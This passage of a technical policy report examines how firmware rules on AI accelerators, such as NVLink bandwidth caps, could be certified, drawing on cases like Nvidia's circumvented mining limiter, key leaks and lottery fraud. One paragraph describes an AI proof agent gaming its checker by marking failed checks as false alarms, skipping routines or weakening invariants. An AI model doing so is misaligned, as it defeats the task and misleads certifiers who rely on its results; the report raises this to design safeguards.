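| The clock keeps correct time | A clock that runs twice as fast resets the counter twice a second | Partly, by timing long transfers against an external clock. |
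| The engineers skipped no important check | Someone marked a real problem as a false alarm | No. The exceptions are in the private source code. |

Gu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they studied the security of Nvidia's confidential mode. They say the main obstacles for outside researchers are missing public specifications, closed binaries and the system's complexity.

The assumptions about the link register and the other processors are the most serious for a governance rule. Both are assumptions that something doesn't exist, and they are specific to Nvidia's design, so nobody can settle them by studying a similar open processor. Nvidia could settle both by showing a certifier the circuit that controls access to the links. If that circuit accepts writes from only one source, an engineer could prove it with tools that chip designers already use, without examining the rest of the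 GPU.

### Is cost still the main obstacle?

For a long time, the obvious objection to formal proof was the amount of work it took. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, GSP-RM, which is roughly estimated at 250,000 lines, would take about 575 person-years, and effort tends to grow faster than program size.

Proving a small piece of enforcement logic correct would not be very expensive. Even a proof as large as seL4's would cost about $6 million at $300,000 per person-year, roughly the price of 200 H100s at $30,000 each, and the byte counter is far smaller than seL4. Nvidia's experience with silver-level proofs also suggests that the added development time can be modest. Xu had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C, but called the actual effect on schedules "a minor annoyance" when engineers applied SPARK to small, well-isolated components.

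AI is further reducing the effort that proofs require. *VeruSAGE* (2025) tested AI agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust, and the best agent completed more than 80 percent of them. Models have improved since then. Because a computer checks the proofs, failed attempts only waste some computing time. However, people had already written the code and specifications for these systems, and had chosen designs that made proofs possible. Firmware like GSP-RM has none of these advantages. Published results for AI-written proofs of commercial firmware are hard to find, and Huang mentions AI only as a tool Intel is exploring to help engineers set up verification tasks.

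Setting up the tasks is a large part of the work, and Beyer and colleagues describe writing the constraints on the firmware's data as one of the most labour-intensive steps. An AI model could draft these constraints, but a mistake in them is more dangerous than a mistake in a proof, because the checker won't catch it. If a draft assumes that no packet exceeds 1 MB and the hardware allows larger ones, the proof will succeed but won't apply to the real chip. If two assumptions contradict each other, such as that a register holds both 8 and 18, no run of the program satisfies them and the tool can "prove" anything.

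The Intel team inserted markers after the assumptions to test whether any run could satisfy the assumptions and reach the markers. For about 30 percent of the markers at the start of a command, no tool found such a run. The team attributes this to the tools' difficulty with long tables rather than to contradictions in the assumptions, but a certifier would have to check the cause in each case.

An AI agent also needs strict limits on what it may change, because it could satisfy the checker by marking a failed check as a false alarm, skipping a routine, or quietly weakening the invariant. A certifier can guard against this with little effort by fixing the specification in advance, rejecting any new exceptions, and having people read the assumptions.

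If a vendor wrote a bandwidth cap as a small, separate component today, the main obstacles would probably be agreeing on the specification and getting a trustworthy model of the link hardware, rather than the cost of proving the code. AI can't do much about the hardware model while the vendor keeps the design private. For GSP-RM as it stands, the cost of proof is also a serious obstacle. Cheaper AI-written proofs may remove that obstacle within a few years, but an AI model given only the firmware still couldn't prove that the link register is the only one that affects the link's bandwidth.

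## How can a correctly certified rule fail on deployed chips?

A proof or a review applies only to the firmware that the certifier examined, and it depends on what people knew about the chip at the time. Chips stay in use for years, during which the vendor releases new firmware, researchers discover new attacks, and the operator has plenty of time with the hardware. So even if the certifier did good work and all five claims behind "bandwidth cap enforced" looked true at signing, each can fail later.

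| Claim behind the certificate | How it can fail later | What would expose or prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the rule | Developers find a way to train large models that the specification doesn't restrict | Regular reviews of the specification |
| The analysed code meets the specification | Someone finds a flaw that the certifier missed | Fresh analysis at intervals, and a way to withdraw the certificate |
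| The analysed code is the code behind the hash | The vendor releases a new version that nobody has analysed | A verifier that accepts only listed hashes, and quick review of updates |
| The hash covers everything that matters | Someone changes a setting or a driver outside the measured image | Measuring those parts too, or a design that ignores them |
| The chip keeps behaving that way in use | An attacker takes over running firmware, loads an old version between checks, or tampers with the chip | Hardware locks, version fuses, restart counters and inspections |

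A stolen attestation key is worse than any of these, because whoever holds it can sign a report containing whatever hashes the verifier expects.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a certified rule is a limit that Nvidia put on a gaming card in 2021. People were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid people for solving computing puzzles, and gamers couldn't find cards in the shops. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for the new RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of cards, called CMP.

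Miners had reason to look for a different driver. Nvidia spokesperson Bryan Del Rizzo said this wouldn't help, because the limiter relied on "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS", the card's startup firmware. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* covers both that statement and the limiter's deactivation a month later.

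In March, Nvidia released driver 470.05, which lacked part of the limiter, to software developers and people testing early versions of Windows. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that the card checked the driver's signature and accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. The driver also had no expiry date. Nvidia said that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it off its website, but other sites already had copies.

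According to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*, the new driver raised an RTX 3060's mining speed from the normal 25 million attempts per second (MH/s) to between 45 and 50, but only if the RTX 3060 was the computer's main graphics card and had a display connected. Otherwise the limiter still took effect after a few minutes.

Nvidia could fix the problem only for cards it hadn't yet shipped. In late April it released driver 466.27, and RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May required that driver or a newer one. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guesses that Nvidia burned fuses in the new chips to block older startup firmware, so that it could also block older drivers. Cards already sold could keep using driver 470.05. Nvidia didn't label the revised cards differently, so buyers couldn't tell them apart.

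Driver 466.27 is also newer than 470.05, despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several branches at once. A verifier with the policy "accept 466.27 or higher" would therefore have accepted 470.05, the driver it needed to reject.

Miners later got around the limiter without Nvidia's help. In August 2021, an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the speed of limited cards from 50 percent of the unrestricted rate to 68 to 70 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu reports in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter* that an RTX 3060 Ti could then reach 41 MH/s instead of about 30, and that the program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers.

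In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored full mining speed on most of NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate cards. A Polish test site confirmed the result, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Later that month NiceHash reached 90 percent of full speed on the RTX 3050 and the 12GB RTX 3080, the two models with the newest version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

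Nvidia removed its crypto-mining limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the release notes for the new driver, 522.25, didn't mention the change. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), and the card's mining speed rose from 75 MH/s with an older driver to over 103 MH/s with 522.25.

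### What the limiter's failure means for a certificate

Nvidia's March 2021 driver, 470.05, had a valid signature, so the card's signature check accepted it even though it removed the rule. A verifier with a list of certified hashes would have rejected the driver because its hash was not on the list, and would also have detected the silent removal in 2022.

That works only if the verifier can see the driver's hash. Part of the limiter was in the host driver, which an H100's attestation report doesn't cover. If Nvidia built a bandwidth cap the same way, a GPU could report the certified firmware while the operator's driver lifted the cap.

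A lab testing the RTX 3060 with driver 470.05 could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. In a rack with no display, it would have seen the limiter working and passed the card. If it had tested that setup for only one minute, it would have seen full speed and failed the card, even though the limiter was about to take effect. A certifier therefore needs a list of the configurations in which operators can run the chip, and has to test the rule for long enough in each.

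The later workarounds are weaker evidence against a bandwidth cap. The mining limiter had to recognise a particular kind of program, and mining software developers could keep changing their programs until it no longer did. A cap on bytes applies to every program, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. A usage log that had to label jobs as "training" or "not training" would have the same weakness as the limiter.

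Nvidia also had less at stake than it would under a legal rule. It sold the RTX 3060 to the public, nobody checked the cards remotely, and no export licence depended on the limiter. A vendor that could lose a licence would probably choose its driver releases more carefully. But Nvidia had a public promise to keep and controlled the chip, firmware and driver, and one of its own drivers still removed the limit less than three weeks after the card went on sale.

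### Code that changes after the startup measurement

A fresh attestation report can contain measurements that are weeks old, because the chip takes them only at startup. An attacker can take control of the firmware after startup without changing any of these measurements.

In 2017 Maxim Goryachy and Mark Ermolov, of the security firm Positive Technologies, showed that this can happen to signed firmware. They ran their own code on Intel's Management Engine, a small processor in PC chipsets that runs closed firmware. Intel's signature checks worked correctly, but one of the signed programs had a bug in how it read a stored data file, and a malformed file let the researchers take control once the program was running. A hash of that program would have been the same before and after the attack.

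Restarting the chip removes an attacker who is present only in working memory. It wouldn't have helped here, because the malformed file stayed in storage and the attack could succeed again at every startup.

The chip could also rehash its firmware at intervals while it runs. This would catch an attacker who altered the instructions, but it can miss one who altered only the program's data, such as a stored limit or the address of the next routine. A fixed hash can't cover this data because it changes constantly in normal use.

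A hardware lock is better suited to a bandwidth cap. At startup, a small piece of firmware would set the number of active links and then set a lock that blocks further changes until the next reset. An attacker who took over GSP-RM later couldn't raise the limit. PC chips already use such locks to protect their startup settings. The certifier would still have to check that the startup code always sets the lock, and that a partial reset or waking from sleep doesn't clear it without running that code again.

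Usage logging can't rely on a lock alone, because some code or circuit has to keep counting for as long as the chip runs. An independent check, such as comparing the log with the cluster's electricity use, would help. If the log showed an idle month but the electricity bill showed full power use, the mismatch would need an explanation, although the comparison wouldn't reveal small omissions.

### Old versions that still load

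When a vendor fixes a flaw, the old firmware still has a valid signature. Unless something blocks the old version, an operator can reinstall it and exploit the flaw.

BlackLotus, malware that ESET analysed in March 2023, worked this way on Windows PCs. Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited in January 2022, but BlackLotus brought an older copy of Microsoft's startup program, which had the flaw and a valid signature, and fully updated PCs accepted it. Microsoft hadn't blocked the old copies because doing so would also have stopped older recovery disks and installation media from working. It began blocking them in stages in May 2023.

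An attestation check can detect an old version more easily than a PC's signature check can, because the old version has a different hash. The certifier takes that hash off the list, and the verifier rejects any chip that reports it. But the verifier learns only what the chip is running at the moment of the check. If checks happen every Monday, an operator could run the certified version on Mondays and the old one for the rest of the week.

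A permanent minimum version closes this gap. The vendor burns a fuse each time it fixes a serious flaw, and the chip refuses any firmware with a lower security version. Nvidia probably did this with the later RTX 3060 cards. Each chip has a limited number of fuses, and a burned fuse can't be restored, so a customer can't go back if the new version breaks an important program. Vendors therefore tend to burn fuses sparingly.

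A signed count of restarts is a milder measure. The operator has to restart the firmware to change versions, so if the count has risen by two since last Monday, the verifier can ask why. Honest operators also restart chips for repairs and updates, so a rise in the count doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

### Development builds and stolen keys

Driver 470.05 was a development build that reached the public by mistake. Engineers need builds with the restrictions switched off, for example to measure what the links can do. It is safest to sign those builds with a separate key that only development chips accept, so that a leaked build won't run on customers' chips.

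Attackers can also steal the signing key. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. The group published two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, along with their keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. There is no public evidence that the keys for signing Nvidia's GPU firmware leaked.

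Firmware keys leaked from the PC maker MSI in 2023. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the stolen files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, a secure boot system, covering 116 MSI products. Each affected PC holds a fingerprint of the matching public key in fuses, so MSI couldn't switch those machines to a new key.

A certificate based on hashes gives some protection against a stolen firmware key. A thief can sign firmware without a cap and the chip will run it, but the firmware's hash won't be on the certifier's list. If the thief also replaces the code that takes the measurements, the new code could record false measurements. On an H100, replacing the early firmware should at least change the attestation key.

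Vendors could keep a public log of every firmware image they sign for deployed chips, and chips could refuse any image that isn't in it. A vendor or thief who made a special version for one customer would then have to log it publicly, where the certifier could see that an unexamined version exists.

### Physical interference

Gu and colleagues write that the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. They note that these attacks are difficult and could easily destroy the chip. That limit is reasonable for protecting a cloud customer's data, but under a governance rule the attacker may be a government that owns thousands of the chips and can sacrifice a few hundred while learning how to attack them.

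Some physical attacks don't require opening the chip. In 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin briefly disturbed the voltage of AMD server processors and got the built-in security processor to run firmware that AMD hadn't signed. They could also extract the secrets used to derive the processor's attestation key. With those secrets, an attacker could produce false attestation reports on another computer.

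Newer server processors have had similar problems. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a processor and its memory. Researchers used it to extract attestation keys from Intel servers with current security updates, and showed that it could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. This matters for any cap that depends on the host driver, because only the CPU's attestation can show which driver is running.

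Physical attacks are harder to repeat across a whole cluster than software attacks. Suppose lifting the cap took one technician a day per chip. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take 10,000 working days, which is expensive for a smuggler, but a government with 200 technicians could finish in ten weeks. Stealing an attestation key might take less work, because one key could sign many reports. The verifier should therefore check that no two machines use the same chip's identity.

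Chip designers can add sensors that detect sudden voltage changes, and tamper-evident seals make interference visible to an inspector. Neither shows up in a firmware hash. A certificate for chips held by a hostile state would need a schedule of inspections, with inspectors choosing at random which servers to open.

### A new hash every five weeks

Ordinary updates are a more frequent problem than firmware the operator shouldn't have loaded, because they install legitimate firmware that nobody has certified. Since GSP-RM ships with the driver, each driver release almost certainly changes the firmware's hash.

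Nvidia updates its data-centre drivers often. Its release list shows 11 Linux versions in the R580 branch by July 2026. Version 580.105.08 came out on 6 November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) and version 580.167.08 on 15 June 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). Over those 221 days, Nvidia released six new Linux versions, including the June one, or about one every 37 days.

Certifying the R580 branch is only part of the work, because NVIDIA also updates other branches. NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026) dates an update to the older R570 branch to 13 January 2026, and release notes from NVIDIA (2026) date a version in the newer R595 branch to 28 April. A certifier could reduce the work by covering a single branch, but customers with newer chips or software may need another one.

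The June release notes also show why a certifier can't dismiss an update as routine. One fix corrected register settings that had been "the polar opposite of what was intended". Another changed how Nvidia programs a register, after reports of persistent NVLink interrupts and slow systems with B200 GPUs. There is no indication that either fix affected link speed, but a certifier responsible for a cap on NVLink would have to check. The notes don't specify whether the change was in the driver or in the GPU's firmware.

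Versions also depend on each other. The June driver won't start on some Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than a certain version. An operator who installs the driver may therefore have to update the VBIOS too, which changes a second set of hashes. The certificate has to cover combinations of versions that work together, not just individual versions.

### How long certification takes

The best public figures on review times come from FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption. US federal agencies have to buy products with validated modules. To validate a module, an accredited lab tests it, and government staff then review the lab's report.

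In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk from the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) says that testing takes two to four months and the whole process about 13 to 15 months. Most of the difference was time spent waiting in the queue. In late September 2025, the government programme had roughly 15 people and 236 modules in process, and it had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, which is longer than a certificate normally lasts.

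Individual records show the same pattern. A security module for Amazon's servers was in process for 377 days and spent 329 of them waiting for the review to start, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from sec-certs, a project that tracks security certificates. An Intel network module waited 250 days out of 341, according to sec-certs.

The queue had mostly cleared by late 2026. On 24 November, the *Modules In Process List* from NIST, the US standards agency, showed 182 modules. Of the 174 listed by name, only 12 were waiting for review, and eight of those had reached that stage since late October. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025. NIST notes that the vendor or the lab can be responsible for a delay.

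Reviews take time even without a long queue. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026, after the lab finished its work. Six months later, NIST still listed the module in the stage for resolving reviewers' comments.

If certifying GPU firmware took 13 to 15 months, the certified version would be about 11 or 12 R580 releases old by the time the certificate was issued. With two to four months of testing and six months of review, it would still be about seven or eight releases old. The comparison is a little unfair, because a team that worked only on one company's chips would be faster than a programme with 15 people and about 100 vendors, but the testing stage alone takes longer than the 37 days between drivers.

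The FIPS programme has sometimes sped up certification by reducing scrutiny. Its reviewers had completed only 19 FIPS 140-3 validations by February 2024, about two years after they started accepting modules, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The programme then offered interim certificates, which involved a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*. Shortening a certificate's life is a sensible way to compensate for a weaker review, and a GPU certifier could do the same for urgent security fixes.

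### When the certificate was wrong

Certification can be slow and still miss a serious flaw for years. Two such cases involve Infineon, a German company whose security chips are in many passports, identity cards and login keys.

In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University found that an Infineon software library had been producing weak keys for RSA, a common encryption and signature method, since 2012 at the latest. The library chose the secret prime numbers behind each key from too small a set. An attacker could calculate the secret key from a 2048-bit public key in at most about 100 years on one processor core, or five weeks on 1,000 cores. Some of the affected chips had certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

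The researchers found the pattern by studying keys that the chips produced, without Infineon's source code. An evaluator with the source might have assumed that the unusual method of choosing primes was harmless. A certifier of a bandwidth cap should likewise keep measuring what deployed chips do after the review ends.

The second flaw became public in September 2024. Thomas Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, found that the time Infineon's library took to do one calculation depended on secret data. Someone with physical access to a device and equipment to measure its electromagnetic emissions could recover its secret signing key. NinjaLab estimated that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the affected chips and library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two most demanding levels of vulnerability analysis, according to a passage from NinjaLab's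 report quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024).

These cases show that 80 evaluations can provide far fewer than 80 independent chances to find a flaw. If each evaluation had independently had even a 5 percent chance of finding this one, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been under 2 percent. Evaluators who use similar methods and start from each other's results tend to miss the same things. The cases don't show that certification is worthless, because nobody has published how many other flaws the evaluators caught.

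The flaw also matters because attestation depends on signing keys. If a chip's attestation key leaked in the same way, the operator could report that the chip was running certified firmware while it ran something else, even if the bandwidth cap's code were correct.

### Reviewing only the differences

The certifier can keep up with updates by reviewing only what changed. If the vendor has reproducible builds, the certifier can rebuild both versions, compare their source, and set aside changes that can't affect the links. A proof reduces the work further, because a computer can recheck it for each release and people step in only when it fails.

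It is hard to know which changes can't affect the links. A memory error anywhere in GSP-RM could undo the cap, so the certifier has to examine every change to GSP-RM, even when the code for the cap hasn't changed.

Reviewing only the differences between releases also can't catch a mistake in the original analysis. The Infineon products went through just under 30 certificate maintenances in addition to the 80 evaluations. Maintenance is the Common Criteria procedure for minor updates, and it focuses on whether a change affects the earlier result. A flaw in unchanged code can survive any number of these reviews. A certifier could review the differences in each release and have a different team repeat the full analysis every two years or so.

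### Expiry dates and grace periods

An expiry date on a certificate requires a new review. FIPS 140-3 certificates normally last five years, but the Infineon flaw went undetected through repeated evaluations for nearly three times that long. Expiry is therefore useful only if the new review uses better methods or different people.

The regulator also has to decide what happens to a chip when its certificate expires. The FIPS programme keeps a "Historical" list and planned to move all modules validated under the previous standard to it after 21 September 2026. According to an archived NIST page, agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems but not in new ones. An export-control agency could similarly stop new sales of a capped chip while letting existing owners keep using theirs. This approach is less suitable for an international agreement, where the chips already in use are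 the main concern.

Expiry dates can conflict with security updates. If a new driver fixes a dangerous flaw, an operator should install it at once, before the certifier has reviewed it. A regulator might allow 60 days on an uncertified version. But if Nvidia releases a driver every 37 days and each one starts a new 60-day period, an operator could stay on uncertified firmware indefinitely. The limit should therefore apply to each chip rather than each version, for example 60 days of uncertified operation in any year.

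### Withdrawing a certificate

Withdrawing a certificate deals with flaws found before it expires. Verifiers have to check a current list of valid certificates, much as they already ask an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked a GPU's keys. This check takes moments, but deciding what to do with the affected chips is much harder.

Estonia faced this choice in 2017, when about 750,000 of its national identity cards turned out to have the weak Infineon keys. Researchers told the government on 30 August. People used the cards every day for online banking, signing contracts and public services, so the government kept them working while it prepared an update. It suspended the affected certificates on 3 November, and cardholders could then renew them online or at a service point. The delay was reasonable because nobody knew of an actual attack, but it meant that keys the government knew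 were weak stayed in use for two months.

Some devices can't be updated. The 2024 flaw affected YubiKey 5 login keys with firmware older than version 5.7, according to SC Media, and owners can't change the firmware on those keys. If a regulator withdrew the certificate over a similar flaw in 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, it would have to either idle $3 billion of hardware or let the chips run under a rule it could no longer verify, and it would be under great pressure to let them run. The rule should therefore set out the consequences of such a flaw in advance, such as a deadline for repairs and extra inspections in the meantime.

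Secrecy before publication is another problem. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret for a while so that attackers can't exploit it before there is a fix. Roche began reporting the 2024 flaw on 19 April, Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had a tested fix, and the flaw became public in early September. With a governance rule, the vendor may be one of the parties that others don't trust, and it would know for months before they did that the certificate was wrong. The certifier should at least require the vendor to report such flaws to it immediately, even if neither publishes them yet.

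### Keeping the enforcement code out of the updates

The most effective remedy is to put the enforcement logic in a part that rarely changes and is measured separately. For example, a small program could set the link limit at startup and lock it, and the hardware would stop GSP-RM from changing it. Nvidia could then release a new GSP-RM every 37 days without affecting the certificate, and the verifier would check only the small program's hash. Lawlor similarly advises FIPS applicants to draw the smallest usable boundary around the module and reuse it as much as possible.

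This depends on the hardware blocking GSP-RM's access to the links, which the certifier would have to confirm once for each chip design. It is also easier for a bandwidth cap than for usage logging. A small program can set a limit without any information about the jobs, but a detailed log needs GSP-RM or the driver to report which job is running and for whom. Logging only a total count of operations from a hardware counter would avoid most of this reliance on GSP-RM and the driver.

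If the cap were in read-only memory, Nvidia couldn't fix a flaw in it on chips already sold. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the read-only startup code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Nvidia and Nintendo could correct it in new consoles but not in the millions already sold. Nvidia could instead keep the small program in updatable firmware, with its own hash and version fuse, and change it only to fix a fault in the cap. If that happened once a year, even a ten-month review would finish before the next version arrived.

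## Whose analysis would distrustful parties accept, and can chips be built to need less of it?

Even if Nvidia put the bandwidth cap in a small program that changes once a year, somebody would still have to examine the program, and people who don't trust Nvidia would have to believe the result. The table compares four possible certifiers.

| Certifier | What access it needs | What the vendor risks | Why a rival might reject the verdict |
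|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | It already has everything | Its reputation, and penalties if it lies | It profits from selling the chips and has to obey its home government |
| A laboratory that the vendor pays | Source code, build tools and register documents, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A leak of trade secrets | The laboratory wants the vendor's next contract |
| A government laboratory | The same, plus any hardware designs the law lets it demand | The government's spies may learn of flaws before customers do | The laboratory may keep quiet about flaws its own side can use |
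| Several parties together | The same for every party, in a room that none of them controls alone | A hostile government studies the code for weaknesses | The vendor may have shown code that isn't in the chips |

There is good evidence from outside computing that it matters who pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there and found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more accurately, and the factories polluted less. A chip regulator could do the same by having vendors pay into a fund and choosing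 the laboratory itself, whereas in the S.A.F.E. programme the vendor chooses the reviewer.

A government laboratory avoids the commercial conflict of interest but has a political one. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers pointed out the next year that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. Leaked documents in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had arranged this, and NIST dropped the generator in 2014. A Chinese engineer would therefore have reason to distrust an American certificate for an Nvidia chip.

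Choosing a laboratory in a neutral country doesn't reliably solve the problem. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines.

In a joint review, each party sends its own experts and can repeat a reproducible build, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone else's word. Microsoft already lets governments read some of its source code in secure rooms, including one it opened in Beijing in 2016. But Nvidia might need a US export licence to show GPU firmware to Chinese officials, and reviewers who found a flaw could keep it for their own use. Both problems would be smaller if the parties had to share only a few hundred lines of enforcement code.

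### Slot machines and approved hashes

Casinos already rely on certified software. A slot machine has to follow rules that a player can't check, such as Nevada's requirement that it return at least 75 percent of the money bet in the long run. The process typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer sends the machine, its source code and its build tools to a testing laboratory. Nevada has a government laboratory, and many other states rely on private ones such as Gaming Laboratories International.
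2. The laboratory reads the code, checks the odds, tests the machine and confirms that the source produces the program inside it.
3. It records the program's hash, and the regulator adds this to a list of approved software.
4. In the casino, an inspector uses separate equipment to calculate the hash of the program in the machine and compares it with the list.

Online betting systems can face more frequent checks. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Sports Wagering Technical Standards* (2021) require a betting platform to be able to verify its critical software at least once every 24 hours and on demand, with a hash of at least 256 bits. The check must cover configurations, libraries, operating system files and parts of the database as well as the main programs. By comparison, an H100 measures its firmware only at startup, and no public document shows whether the measurements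 include its NVLink settings. Under the Connecticut rule, however, the platform verifies itself, so altered software could falsely report a match.

Slot machines are easier to check than GPUs because an inspector can read the program with outside equipment, while a GPU's measurements come from the GPU itself. The state can also close a casino that breaks the rules, so manufacturers and casinos accept the state's list. The United States and China have no such authority above them.

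Even in this system, an insider can cheat. In the early 1990s Ron Harris, a programmer at Nevada's gaming regulator, had access to slot machines' source code so that he could look for flaws. He altered some machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular pattern.

### How Eddie Tipton rigged certified lottery machines

Eddie Tipton, the information-security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, wrote the software for the random number generators that the association built for state lotteries. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) concerns three of these machines, which Wisconsin received in 2004.

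The machines were supposed to use a Geiger counter's reading of background radiation as the starting value, or seed, for an algorithm that picked the winning numbers. On certain days, Tipton's extra code used a predictable seed instead. According to Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery*, this reduced the possible results of a $16.5 million Iowa drawing in 2010 from nearly 11 million to a few hundred.

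In Wisconsin, the code took effect only after 8 p.m. on day 147, 327 or 363 of the year, and only if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday. The state held about 314 of its twice-weekly Megabucks drawings between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010, and only four met these conditions. A laboratory could have run a machine a million times on an ordinary afternoon and seen nothing wrong. Even on a rigged date, a single result would have looked random, so a tester would have had to set the clock to the right evening, repeat the drawing and notice that the same numbers came back.

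The machines ran Tipton's code, but the certifier probably never saw it and may have been right about the code it did examine. The lottery association submitted its code for outside verification, and a forensic analysis for the Wisconsin Department of Justice found that the rigged file was not the one it had submitted. An investigator also stated in an affidavit, described by the ABA Journal, that the code was installed after a security firm's audit.

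How Tipton made the switch is less certain. Robert Rhodes, a friend who claimed a Wisconsin jackpot for him, told investigators that Tipton had described compiling the software on camera while an outside auditor watched online. According to Rhodes, Tipton said he had still managed to insert his own file, with the same size and checksum as the real one. This is weaker evidence than the forensic analysis because Rhodes was a co-defendant repeating what Tipton had told him.

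The story is technically plausible. A checksum is a short number for catching accidental errors, and an attacker can match the simpler kinds by adjusting a few spare bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic hash such as SHA-256. But even SHA-256 wouldn't have helped if the auditor had calculated the hash after the switch, because the rigged file would have matched it at every later inspection. A certifier therefore has to build the firmware on its own computer rather than watch the vendor build it.

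Police caught Tipton through ordinary police work. Colleagues recognised his voice in a shop's video of the man who bought the Iowa ticket. According to The Gazette, he admitted in court that he had tampered with the generators so that others could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas. In 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

Investigators could work out how the code operated because Wisconsin had kept its old machines. Their hard drives still held the original software, while Iowa's were blank by then, according to Artful Living. A chip regulator could similarly keep a few accelerators from each large installation, with their firmware intact, for later examination. Colorado responded to the fraud by separating the roles that Tipton had combined. It now buys its generators from an independent vendor, and two gaming laboratories and forensic auditing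 firms certify them, according to Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*.

### China's questions about the H20

In 2025 China asked Nvidia to show that a function did not exist, which is much harder than finding code that exists, as investigators had to do in the Tipton case.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator's statement referred to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no technical evidence.

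Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors for remote access or control. In a 5 August blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such features would help hackers and that Nvidia shouldn't build them. A social media account linked to Chinese state television then called the H20 unsafe. Later that month, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause work on it. The regulator doesn't seem to have published a finding.

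Besides its denial, Nvidia could have offered its source code and a reproducible build. These would have been useful evidence but couldn't have settled the question, because reviewers can miss a secret command and source code doesn't reveal what is in the circuits. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so even perfect evidence might not have changed the outcome.

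Any governance certificate could face the same dispute. An American export official wants evidence that the bandwidth cap works and that the customer can't remove it, while a Chinese customer wants evidence that the chip has no hidden controls, such as a command that lets Washington turn it off. Code that only Nvidia can change reassures the official but worries the customer. To satisfy both, the certificate would have to state that the chip enforces the rule and has no hidden controls. Establishing the absence of hidden controls may be feasible for a few hundred instructions of enforcement code, but not for the roughly 850,000 in GSP-RM.

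### The case for reviewing existing firmware

New hardware can't help with the accelerators already in data centres, and replacing them would take years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of about 4 to 8 years. A firmware update could reach existing chips much sooner. A regulator that wants usage records in 2027 will therefore probably have to rely on the processors and firmware that chips already have.

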